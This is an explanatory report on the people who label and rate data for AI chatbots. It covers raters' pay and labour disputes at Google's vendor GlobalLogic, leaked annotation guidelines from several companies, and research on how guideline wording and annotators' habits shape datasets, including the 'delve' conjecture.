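In January 2025 Levario and other union members used the company's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic restricted the channels, and about a week after that it fired Levario, who says the stated reason was a breach of the new policy. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports that the union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise. In a recording the union shared, a manager encourages staff to post memes and jokes but says talk of money and days off is not "work-appropriate to share with everyone".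 GlobalLogic did not immediately comment to Eidelson and declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied, "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet," and said it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct.

GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025. In August more than 200 people on Google's AI projects lost their jobs, most of them at GlobalLogic. Andrew Lauzon, who got his termination email on August 15, asked why and heard only that the project was being wound down. Many workers believed the company was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. Others feared they had trained their own replacement, because internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was developing an AI system that could do the rating.

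None of these explanations is established, and more than one may be true. Google does use software for some of this work. The 2026 model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a document describing the model and its tests, includes safety results from automated rather than human evaluations. This is consistent with the raters' fear, but the card covers only some of Google's internal safety tests, and a company can automate some tests while hiring people for others.

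Google has argued that the vendor is the employer, but in April 2026 the labor board ruled in a separate case that Google was a joint employer of workers at another vendor, Accenture Flex, and ordered it to bargain with their union. Smith (2026) reported in *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* that the company would contest the decision. The workers in that case were writers and design analysts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026), so the ruling does not settle who is responsible for GlobalLogic's raters.

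### Prompts outside a rater's expertise

In December 2024 Google changed the rule on which prompts GlobalLogic's raters could skip. TechCrunch saw the internal guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised its report. Previously, raters were to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were now to judge the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

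One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass a task to someone better qualified. Google answered that raters also give feedback on style, format and other things besides content. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were supposed to judge only what they understood.

If a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, a rater who used to be a teacher can tell whether the answer is clear, but not whether the dose is right. The rater would have skipped this task under the old rule, but now rates the answer's clarity and leaves a note. This is sensible if engineers then ignore the rater's opinion of the dose. But if a program simply averages everyone's overall scores, a dangerous answer can do well. For example, if four former teachers give a fluent answer 6 out of 7 and a pharmacist gives it 2, the average is 5.2.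 Neither Engadget's account nor Google's reply explains what happens to the notes.

How the ratings affect Gemini is also unclear. Google told Engadget that they "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. That would rule out training directly on individual ratings, but the raters could still influence what users get if engineers compare two versions of Gemini by average rating and release the higher-scoring one.

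Google made a related statement to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which collects and scores AI companies' disclosures. When asked how it acquires data for its model, the company says in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that "Humans do not create new data". But Levario often rewrote the model's answers, and a rewritten answer looks very much like new data. Both accounts can be true if Google used the rewritten answers only for evaluation, or if it was describing only the huge collection of text on which a model first trains. Nobody outside the company knows which explanation is right, so they can't trace a rater's correction to a change in Gemini.

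The new rule shows that Google asked some raters to judge answers they could not fully check, but not that Gemini became less accurate. Google pointed to its new benchmark, FACTS Grounding, as another check on accuracy. FACTS Grounding tests whether an answer is faithful to material the user supplies, so it would not detect a wrong dose in an answer to a parent who supplied only the question.

Both versions of the rule work best when raters recognise that they lack the knowledge a task requires. Someone who can't program will notice that a question is about programming. But a rater who doesn't know the harbour town won't realise that the vermin post requires specialist knowledge, so they will neither skip it nor leave a note.

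### Hateful language from the user

Raters need a different kind of rule when the hateful language comes from the user. If someone pastes in the vermin post and asks for it in French, a faithful translation has to repeat the insult. The rater must know whether that counts against the answer.

Google's published rules do not settle this. On December 17, 2024, the company revised its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, which lists what people may not do with its AI tools. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said it had added exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses and had not changed how it enforces the policy.

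That policy applies to users. Instructions for raters could let the model repeat a slur that the user typed but not introduce one, or could forbid the word altogether. Either rule would be compatible with the published exceptions, so Google could have loosened its raters' instructions in 2025 without changing the public policy. Even if it did, that alone would not show that Gemini repeated slurs more often. Testing that would require giving the same prompts to versions of the model from before and after the change.

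### Leaked guidelines from other companies

Most of what outsiders know about other companies' commercial guidelines comes from leaks. The magazine Inc. obtained safety guidelines from Surge AI, a vendor that recruits contractors through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech to help train models such as Anthropic's Claude. Under these guidelines, according to Futurism, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing all gay people of pushing an agenda, but may tell a joke about gay people if it is not insulting and puts nobody at risk. It should not explain how to break into an office building, but can say in general terms that burglars avoid security and look for unsecured entrances.

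These examples show annotators that the subject of a request does not decide its label. They help less with a joke that is affectionate in one community and insulting in another. The guidelines also tell annotators that the chatbot should not encourage anything "illegal", but laws differ between countries.

Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. But it was last updated in July 2024, so at least part of it was more recent than Surge implied. Surge's statement doesn't settle whether contractors ever labelled data for a customer under these rules, and reading them as Claude's rules would be a mistake.

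Another Surge document was more directly connected to Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* described a spreadsheet of sites that gig workers were to use or avoid while helping to improve the model's answers. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider alerted the company. Such a list can affect which facts annotators accept as correct, but it doesn't show which sites Claude learned from overall, because a model is trained on an enormous amount of text before any annotator sees its answers.

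Meta's leaked standards were much longer, at more than 200 pages. Reuters obtained the document, which, in words quoted by Willison (2025), sets out what "staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviors". It allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children and to give false medical information. TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety* added that the medical information needed some kind of disclaimer, and that the model could answer a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with one of her holding an enormous fish. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said that it was revising it.

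Better training or a higher accuracy target would only have made annotators apply the rule about children more reliably. Someone had to object to the rule itself, and objecting became much easier after the leak.

Scale AI, whose customers include several large AI companies, left other files in public Google documents. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, they included at least seven manuals on Bard, some with instructions for contractors on how to address its difficulty in answering complex questions. Meta's files held labelled audio clips and standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be. The files on Elon Musk's xAI covered at least ten projects, including Project Xylophone, which used 700 prompts to improve conversation on a wide range of subjects. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta did not respond.

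These documents are a poor basis for comparing how strict the companies are, because one guideline covers what a chatbot should refuse and another covers how it should sound. They do show that much of the work was still about ordinary conversation. Some contractors also read real conversations. Four people who reviewed chats for Meta through Alignerr and Scale's platform Outlier told Business Insider that the chats often included users' names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025).

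xAI soon moved away from general conversation. It calls its annotators tutors, and in September 2025 Business Insider reported that it had laid off at least 500 people from its annotation team. The company was cutting back on generalists and said it would make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger. This need not mean that the generalists had done poor work. Once a model can hold an ordinary conversation well, another thousand labels on small talk will probably improve it less than a few hundred on tax law or chemistry.

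### The market in 2026

Vendors now recruit doctors, lawyers, accountants, programmers and scientists, and often ask them to do more than choose between two answers. Surge's domain experts write rubrics, which are scorecards for a model's answers, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. For the question about the child's medicine, a rubric might give one point for the correct dose and another for asking how much the child weighs. Once a pharmacist has written the rubric, a program can use it to score thousands of answers. This may be why an hour of a specialist's time can be worth far more to an AI company than an hour of rating.

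Surge's other annotators still compare answers and explain their choices, or try to make a model break its safety rules. Since 2024 the company has also supplied practice environments for AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Experts who help build these environments have to know what finished work looks like in their field and how a program could check that it is finished.

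The best public figures on pay are advertised rates. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* draws on the vendors' own job boards and covers November 7 to December 4, 2026. It counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on the last day. For roles open to US residents, the median across all platforms was $90 an hour for mathematics and science, and the same for safety testing. The table below shows the platforms with the highest and lowest median in several fields.

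| Field | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| English | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) |

The lowest-paying platform advertises a rate for lawyers that is only slightly higher than a GlobalLogic generalist's pay in 2025. Rates may differ partly because platforms hire in different places. AITraining.jobs gives this as one reason why Surge advertises 25 times as much as another vendor, Welo Data, across law, medicine and finance combined. But even for roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform typically advertises more than four times as much as the lowest for the same kind of work.

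The row for English is the hardest to interpret. English is the most commonly listed language, and no company needs to pay $160 an hour just to find someone who speaks it, so the better-paid roles must require other skills. A speaker of another language may also earn a high rate because they are an engineer. AfterQuery advertises the highest rate for multilingual and localisation work, but that category covers translation and many other tasks, so the rate doesn't measure what companies pay for knowledge of a community's slang or politics.

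Local cultural knowledge is also harder to sell. A vendor can check a doctor's licence or a lawyer's degree, but nobody issues a certificate for understanding a town's humour. Vendors will also have no role to advertise unless an AI company knows it needs someone with that knowledge.

An advertised rate is only an offer, since a vendor can post a role at $180 an hour and hire nobody, or hire someone and supply two hours of work a week. Advertised rates also provide little information about workers in poorer countries. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, cites a 2025 investigation in which Scale AI's workers in the Philippines, who were labelling data for Google's self-driving cars, reported earning less than the legal minimum wage.

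### Do poor conditions produce worse labels?

The broadest survey of American data workers is the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union produced with the campaign group TechEquity. It draws on responses from 160 workers and 15 long interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to about $22,600 a year. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 for each hour at the computer.

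More than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The union concludes that workers' lack of control over their work leads to riskier AI systems.

The survey is good evidence that many data workers feel rushed and unprepared, but much weaker evidence about the systems they work on. Some respondents rate search results rather than chatbots. The union organising these workers has an interest in the findings, and unhappy workers may be more willing to answer its questions. Most importantly, workers' own reports can't show how many of their labels were wrong, or whether more time would have reduced their mistakes.

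The effect of instructions is better documented than the effect of pay or time. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a detailed guideline raised agreement among annotators, which makes the complaint about training more worrying. The experiment did not test wages or time limits.

Time limits probably matter too. Checking a claim in a chatbot's answer can take ten minutes, and a rater who has three will have to trust the answer or guess. But the size of the effect must depend on the task, because three minutes is plenty for deciding which of two short poems rhymes better. To measure the effect, a company could randomly give raters three or ten minutes for the same answers and have experts check their ratings.

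Low pay could lower the quality of labels even when raters are careful. In their letter, GlobalLogic's raters write that colleagues turned down posts as reviewers and team leaders because the extra responsibility paid too little. If so, fewer experienced people were available to catch other raters' mistakes. They also mention high turnover, which would mean more labels came from people still learning the guidelines.

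Raters who fear losing their jobs may give the expected answer rather than report that they think a guideline is wrong. OpenAI's annotators on InstructGPT could ask researchers about hard cases, but Fraizer reports that content moderators at GlobalLogic are not allowed to ask each other too many questions, even though they have to maintain 97% accuracy.

GlobalLogic may already have data that could help test whether pay affects error rates. Some of its super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour and others earned $18 to $22 for the same work, so it could compare their errors. A difference would not prove that pay was the cause, because the better-paid raters worked directly for GlobalLogic, and some had been there since 2023 and had more practice.

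## When the wording of instructions shows up in the data

Even well-paid annotators with plenty of time can pick up accidental features of a guideline and repeat them. Instruction bias is a pattern in a dataset that comes from the wording, examples or order of the guideline. It is easiest to detect when annotators write text instead of choosing a label, because the guideline's words can then appear in the data.

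### The word "like" in a film dataset

In *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Hansen and Søgaard (2021) tracked the use of one word in CCPE-M, a collection of conversations about films. "Wizard-of-Oz" means that a person plays the part of a digital assistant. In this case, that person typed questions about the user's taste in films, a computer read them aloud, and the user answered by voice.

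The assistants' guideline had 324 words, and 20 of them were forms of *like*. The assistants used the word in their opening turn in 72% of the dialogues. When they did, users repeated it in 58% of their first replies.

Hansen and Søgaard then trained a program based on BERT, an early language model, to find sentences that express a preference and label what the preference is for, such as a film or a genre. They tested it on sentences where they had replaced the verb *like*, and on 211 sentences from Reddit discussions about films. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

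| Test sentences | Original training data | More varied training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("I like Terminator 2") | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| "love" | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| "was incredibly affected by" | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| "have as my all time favorite movie" | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| "am out of this world passionate about" | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| Reddit | 65.9 | 67.5 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of 5.3 points, comes from replacing *like* with the most elaborate of the synonymous phrases. Replacing it with *love* lowered the score by only a quarter of a point. The program clearly worked without the word *like*, but it did worse with long phrases that few people would use about Terminator 2.

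To make the training data more varied, Hansen and Søgaard replaced about a fifth of the *likes* with phrases from a thesaurus, such as "get a kick out of". None of these phrases appeared in the test sentences, yet scores on all three long paraphrases rose, so a lack of variety in the training data was part of the problem.

On Reddit, the program scored 13.2 points lower than on the original test, and the varied training recovered only 1.6 of those points. Much of the gap probably has other causes. Redditors write their comments instead of speaking them, and 56% of the Reddit sentences expressed a preference for a film or series, compared with 30% in the original test.

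The film dialogues also lack a comparison group, because nobody collected dialogues under a guideline that avoided *like*, the ordinary English word for this kind of preference. In a small experiment with 120 replies, Hansen and Søgaard told crowdworkers to imagine being asked which films they *like*, *love* or *prefer*, and the workers tended to answer with the verb in the question. This is evidence that the wording of the assistant's question affects the user's answer, but not that the guideline affects the wording of the assistant's question.

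Hansen and Søgaard compared the effect of two guidelines used for Taskmaster-1, a dataset that includes conversations about booking cinema tickets. The guidelines listed the booking details in different orders. Hansen and Søgaard looked at about 900 dialogues that mentioned the film, the city and the theatre. When the guideline put the film before the city, the film came up first in 75% of dialogues. When it put the city first, the film still came up first in 57%.

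The order of the other details barely changed, although the second guideline appears to have reversed the whole list. The film came before the theatre in 88% of dialogues under the first guideline and 86% under the second, and the city came before the theatre in 90% and 92%. People usually settle on a film and a city before they pick a theatre, so the guideline seems to have mattered only where the task left the order open.

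### Example items in fourteen benchmarks

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same problem in 14 benchmarks, which are datasets for testing models. Most consist of questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading a guideline with a few examples. The researchers read the examples for recurring strings of two or more words, merged near-identical strings, and kept the most frequent as the guideline's dominant pattern. They then used a program to search the crowdworkers' questions for that pattern.

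One of the benchmarks, MC-Taco, tests common sense about time. Its guideline gave three examples of questions about how long an event lasts: "how long did Jack play basketball?", "how long did he do his homework?" and "how long did it take for him to get the Visa?" All three follow the pattern of "how long" plus an auxiliary verb such as *did* or *was*. Crowdworkers could have begun their own questions with "For how much time" or "What is the duration of", but 87.6% of the duration questions in the dataset fit the same pattern, including "How long was his mother ill?"

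Across the 14 benchmarks, the dominant pattern covered 73% of the examples in the guidelines on average and about 61% of the items crowdworkers wrote. In five benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the crowdworkers' items than in the examples.

Some of these patterns are too broad to prove much. For several benchmarks, the pattern is just *what* followed by an auxiliary verb, which fits a large share of English questions under any guideline. "How long" is also the obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching that benchmark's guideline. Their better evidence is a small trial in which graduate students wrote questions for two benchmarks, with and without the examples.

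| Pattern | Guideline's examples | Published dataset | Students shown examples | Students shown none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long" (MC-Taco) | 100% | 88% | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" (Quoref) | 36% | 57–60% | 32% | 8% |

Only ten people took part, so the percentages are rough, but examples had a large effect in both tasks. The trial also gives an idea of how much repetition to expect without any bias, since more than a third of the duration questions began with "how long" even when students had seen no examples.

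The researchers next trained models only on items with the dominant pattern and tested them on items with and without it. The clearest result was on DROP, a benchmark of reading and arithmetic whose dominant pattern is "how many" followed by a word such as *yards* or *touchdowns*. The model scored 75.7 on items with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. When trained on the full dataset, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The items without the pattern were therefore no harder, and the first model did poorly on them because its training data had included none.

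The effect is smaller in practice because real training sets contain both kinds of item. With full training data, the smaller models averaged 56.4 on items with the pattern and 52.4 on items without it. A larger version of T5, a Google language model, averaged 54.8 and 53.4, and on three of six benchmarks it did better on items without the pattern. Parmar and colleagues conclude that large models are generally less sensitive to instruction bias. But when they repeated the test with BART, another family of models, the larger version's score dropped about as much as the smaller one's.

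### The habits of individual annotators

A dataset can also reflect the habits of the people who wrote it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three benchmarks in which a few crowdworkers wrote most of the items. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

The researchers first gave a model the writer's ID number along with each item. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and by just under two points on the other two benchmarks, though one of those gains could easily be due to chance. A model could also often identify an item's writer from the text alone.

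They then tested models on items written by people whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for each of five groups of these writers, compared with a random split of the data. On the other benchmarks, it fell for some groups and rose for others.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the model did worse on unfamiliar writers because their questions were harder. They moved some of a held-out writer's items into the training data. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on that writer's remaining items quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had done worse because it lacked examples of the writer's habits. On MNLI, the largest of the three datasets, accuracy hardly changed.

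Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on items written by people who wrote none of the training data. This exposes writers' personal habits but would miss instruction bias, because new writers who read the same three examples about basketball, homework and a visa will probably also write "how long". To detect instruction bias, a team needs items written under a second guideline, or text that people wrote without one.

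### Four guidelines and four groups of annotators

In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) varied both the guideline and the annotators. They took 600 sentences from web pages about cloning and the minimum wage, and adapted four guidelines from earlier projects on finding arguments in text. They recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person labelled about ten sentences under one guideline, and each sentence received 16 labels, one for each combination of guideline and group.

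The table shows all 16 labels for the sentence "The White House proposed to increase minimum wages to $10.10."

| What annotators had to find | Liberal women | Liberal men | Conservative women | Conservative men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An opinionated claim | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. A statement for or against the topic | For | No | For | For |
| 3. Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | No | No | For | For |
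| 4. Evidence for or against the topic | No | No | No | No |

Each cell is one person's answer, so we can't conclude much about the groups from this sentence alone. Over all 600 sentences, Jakobsen and colleagues found no significant difference by politics, gender or age under guideline 1. Labels differed significantly by politics and gender under guideline 2, and by all three under guidelines 3 and 4. Conservative men accepted more sentences as arguments than the other groups. A team that used only guideline 1 could have reported that annotators' backgrounds made no difference, even though labels for the same sentences differed by background under guideline 4.

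One reason may be that guideline 1 offered only two labels, while people following guidelines 2 and 3 also had to say which side a sentence was on, which gave them more ways to differ. But guideline 4 also offered only two labels, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also tested each guideline separately, and these tests do not establish how much larger the gaps were under one guideline than under another.

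Guideline 1 was not the fairest by every measure. The groups found claims at similar rates under it but often in different sentences, so agreement between them was low. Jakobsen and colleagues also trained a model on about 17,000 sentences that an earlier project had labelled, and compared its predictions with each group's labels. The gap between groups was widest under guideline 1, where the model's F1 score was 0.63 against liberal men's labels and 0.59 against conservative men's. The difference is small, but similar label rates don't guarantee that a model will reflect each group's judgments equally well.

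Annotators' background mattered much less in a newer experiment on bias in the news. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to rate articles from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias, and varied the definitions at random. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition was about loaded word choice and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels for people. The effects of annotators' political orientation and attitudes to gender were below 0.1 points. For political bias, the choice of definition moved the average by only about 0.2 points.

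Wessel and colleagues also wrote a short and a long version of each definition, and length made a difference only for linguistic bias. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a detailed guideline greatly raised agreement on hate speech. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the longer definitions of media bias only explained the same idea more fully, with more examples, and gave no rules for borderline cases. Longer instructions probably help when they settle cases that annotators would otherwise decide for themselves.

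### Scoring answers or choosing between them

The format of a question can also change the labels. An annotator might rate two answers about the vermin post 4 out of 5 each but still prefer one when comparing them side by side.

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compared two labelling formats on 720 items from a dataset that Anthropic had published for training assistants. Each item was a conversation with two possible answers from a model. In one format, students scored each answer from 1 to 5 for quality. In the other, they chose the better answer, or neither, and said how much better it was. Two of the 33 computer science students in the study labelled each item, using both formats at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

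Agreement between students was nearly the same for scores and pairwise choices. Kappa was 0.38 when the researchers converted scores into preferences and 0.40 for direct choices, although companies usually collect pairwise choices because they expect them to be more reliable. But a student's scores and direct choice gave the same result only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the formats, and in 12% of cases the student's preference was reversed. The items on which two students strongly disagreed also mostly differed between the formats.

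Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that scores and choices measure different things. They may be right, but no student repeated a task in the same format, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. Two different students making direct choices agreed 59% of the time, almost exactly as often as one student agreed with themselves across formats.

The format of the feedback can also affect the finished model. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that people preferred models trained on feedback about how good an answer is over models trained only on which answer is better.

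### Does this apply to today's assistants?

Most of the evidence on instruction bias comes from crowdworkers who wrote short texts for models that are tiny by current standards, and some of it will not carry over to modern assistants. A modern assistant is trained on so much other text that it will understand people who say they love a film even if every training dialogue used *like*. In a preference comparison, annotators write no text for the assistant to imitate, so a word used often in the guideline cannot pass directly into its answers. Demonstrations are closer to the older tasks because annotators write the text that the assistant learns to imitate.

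A guideline can still affect comparisons through its criteria. If it praises answers that ask for context, annotators will favour an answer to the vermin post that asks who was on the boat, and the assistant may start asking for context even when a post is clear. InstructGPT's researchers suspected that their advice on epistemic humility had caused hedging in a similar way. When OpenAI reversed its priorities between training and evaluation, it assumed that annotators would choose differently under different instructions.

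This influence is mostly intentional. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes InstructGPT's annotators as extensions of the researchers, employed to pass on the researchers' preferences. Hansen and Søgaard reserve the term *guideline bias* for unintended effects. InstructGPT's hedging would count as guideline bias, but a general preference for truthful answers would not.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of clips from a simple driving game and asked which they preferred. The car in one clip might have collected more points so far, while the car in the other had made better decisions. Changing only the question shifted people's choices towards one standard or the other, but the effect was significant only in some settings. Choosing between chatbot answers is a different task, though it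 also leaves people room to decide what "better" means.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested what information annotators need when they compare chatbot answers. A reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 improved to 71.4 with labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers. It reached 72.1 when annotators also had guidelines and notes on each item, such as the type of task and how controversial it was, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other AI models. The guidelines and notes were tested together, so the effect of the guidelines alone is unknown. Their combined gain of 0.7 points was also small, since differences between the sets of items in the three conditions could account for up to 0.6 points. Access to search engines and other AI models seems to have helped more than better instructions.

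Annotators' inconsistency makes any effect of wording harder to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the task. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much the verdicts depend on whose answers a team keeps, rather than on the wording, and some people might be inconsistent under any wording.

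Accidental wording in a guideline can probably change how a modern assistant behaves, but none of these projects tested this directly by training two assistants on comparisons that annotators made under differently worded guidelines. There is much stronger evidence that definitions and examples change what annotators do.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave examples out of the instructions. In the student trial, this reduced repetition and produced about twice as many different patterns. It suits tasks where annotators write questions and variety is the aim, but it would be a bad idea when labeling data for a hate speech filter, where examples help annotators apply the same rule to the vermin post.

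Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping the examples but varying them, for instance by showing each annotator a random selection from a growing pool. They did not test this. A longer fixed list may not be enough, since the five benchmarks in which crowdworkers amplified the pattern tended to have more examples than average. They also recommend searching for repeated phrases during collection, while the team can still change the guideline.

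Repairing a dataset afterwards has had mixed results. Hansen and Søgaard's thesaurus replacements helped with unusual phrases but did little for the Reddit sentences. The method also requires someone to know which word to replace, and it cannot correct a bad definition.

Another approach is to collect labels in more than one way. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) tested this on labeling how sentences are connected, for example by cause or contrast, when no word such as *because* marks the connection. Each of its two task designs was weak on certain relations, and mixing them had benefits in the experiments. Dsouza and Kovatchev had less success combining scores with pairwise choices. Overall agreement hardly changed, and the ambiguous items still had no clear label.

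Wessel and colleagues recommend that anyone using a language model as an annotator try at least two definitions and report how much the labels change, because the models in their experiment were even more sensitive to definitions than people were. They also ask researchers to publish the exact wording of every definition. Parmar and colleagues could study 14 benchmarks only because the creators had shared their instructions, and outsiders cannot do the same kind of study on most commercial assistants.

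## Whether Nigerian annotators changed how chatbots write

Annotators also have language habits that don't come from guidelines. The best-known claim about such habits concerns *delve*, a word ChatGPT used so often that many readers took it as a sign of machine writing. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that *delves* appeared 0.2 times per million words in biomedical abstracts on PubMed from 2020 and 14 times per million in those from early 2024. When they had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts based on 2020 papers, it used the word 183 times per million.

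### The conjecture

In 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that he had noticed *delve* in a cold pitch, and suggested that the word was a sign of bad writing. Many who objected were Nigerians, for whom it is an ordinary word in formal prose. That April the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested an explanation in his column *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. AI companies pay people in countries such as Nigeria, where English is excellent and wages are low, to choose between a model's answers. Those people may have chosen answers in the kind of English they would write themselves, and the model may have learned to write that way. The programmer Simon Willison called this "a pretty solid theory".

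*Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) gives a later version of the story, in which the model picks up Nigerian usage from the web pages on which it first trains, and annotators play no part. Juzek and Ward's counts make that version unlikely. Per million words, *delves* appears about 0.5 times on Wikipedia and 3 times in abstracts on the preprint site arXiv, so a model that only reproduced the word frequencies of its training text would not use it 183 times.

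Hern's version depends on four assumptions. AI companies must have used African annotators to compare answers in English. Those annotators must favour *delve* in their own English. They must have preferred answers that contained it or similar words. And training must have turned that preference into a habit strong enough for readers to notice.

### Who compared the answers

People in Africa did this kind of work. In *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) interviewed a Kenyan he calls Victor, who worked for Scale AI's platform Remotasks. The instructions for one of Victor's tasks were nearly identical to those OpenAI used, so he had probably helped train ChatGPT, for about $3 an hour. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) confirms that contractors around the world supported training from human feedback, but names no countries or customers.

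The evidence for Nigeria is thinner. Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South* quotes a rater in Jibowu, Nigeria, who worked for the vendor Hugo. An undated job advertisement, *AI Training for Igbo Writers*, sought people in Nigeria to rank a model's answers in Igbo. Neither shows that a Nigerian worked on ChatGPT's English. In OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's annotators, the only African respondent was from Zimbabwe. ChatGPT's annotators may have been a different, larger group, but OpenAI did not comment when Dzieza asked how many annotators it had or where they lived.

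People who repeat the conjecture often cite the Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour on an OpenAI project. Those workers labelled violent and hateful material so that ChatGPT could recognise it, and labelling a text as abusive doesn't show which words the annotator prefers to use.

Even the vendors may not know where their annotators were. Victor earned double the Kenyan rate by taking tasks in Malaysia, and other workers used proxy servers and fake IDs. One Kenyan with accounts in several countries used ChatGPT to rate another chatbot's answers, so those labels were ChatGPT's ratings rather than his own. Many other annotators were in the United States, including most of the eight chatbot trainers Dzieza found on sites that appear to belong to Surge AI.

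### Is *delve* a Nigerian word?

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) compared pairs of neighbouring words in a collection of written Nigerian English and one of US English. A form of *delve* appeared in 5 of about 400,000 Nigerian pairs and 22 of about 7 million American ones, making it about four times as common in the Nigerian collection. But five pairs are very few, and one author who was fond of the word could have written them all.

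Juzek and Ward compared varieties of English within a single project, the International Corpus of English. They looked at 21 words, including *delve*, *intricate* and *underscore*, that had spiked in PubMed and that ChatGPT overused. They found no evidence that these words were especially common in any one variety. Their comparison is fairer than Chooi's, which took its Nigerian texts from the same project but its American texts from another collection with a different mix of genres. However, most of the project's national collections contain only about a million words, so a real difference in a rare word could easily go undetected.

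Annotators could also have liked *delve* without using it much themselves. Readers who have to judge an unfamiliar text quickly may take a formal word as a sign of quality, wherever they are from. If so, annotators would have taught ChatGPT to use *delve*, but not because they were Nigerian.

### Two experiments on readers

Juzek and Ward first tested readers' preferences on 201 people in India. Readers chose between two abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 had written for the same scientific paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. In half of the 30 pairs, one abstract had *delve* in its opening sentence.

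The readers showed no significant preference overall. When an abstract opened with *delve*, about 58% chose the other one. In the remaining pairs, about 52% chose the abstract with the favoured words, which could easily be chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some readers already associated *delve* with ChatGPT and avoided abstracts that used it. The test was also flawed because requiring ChatGPT to insert a word like *surpasses* where it doesn't fit makes an abstract worse.

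In their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) made the pairs in a less clumsy way. They had two versions of Meta's small model Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, using the base model, from before post-training, and the Instruct model, from after it. Instruct used *nuanced* more than 80 times as often as the base model and *firstly* 49 times as often. Some words, such as *radar*, were on the list only because a few abstracts were about radar.

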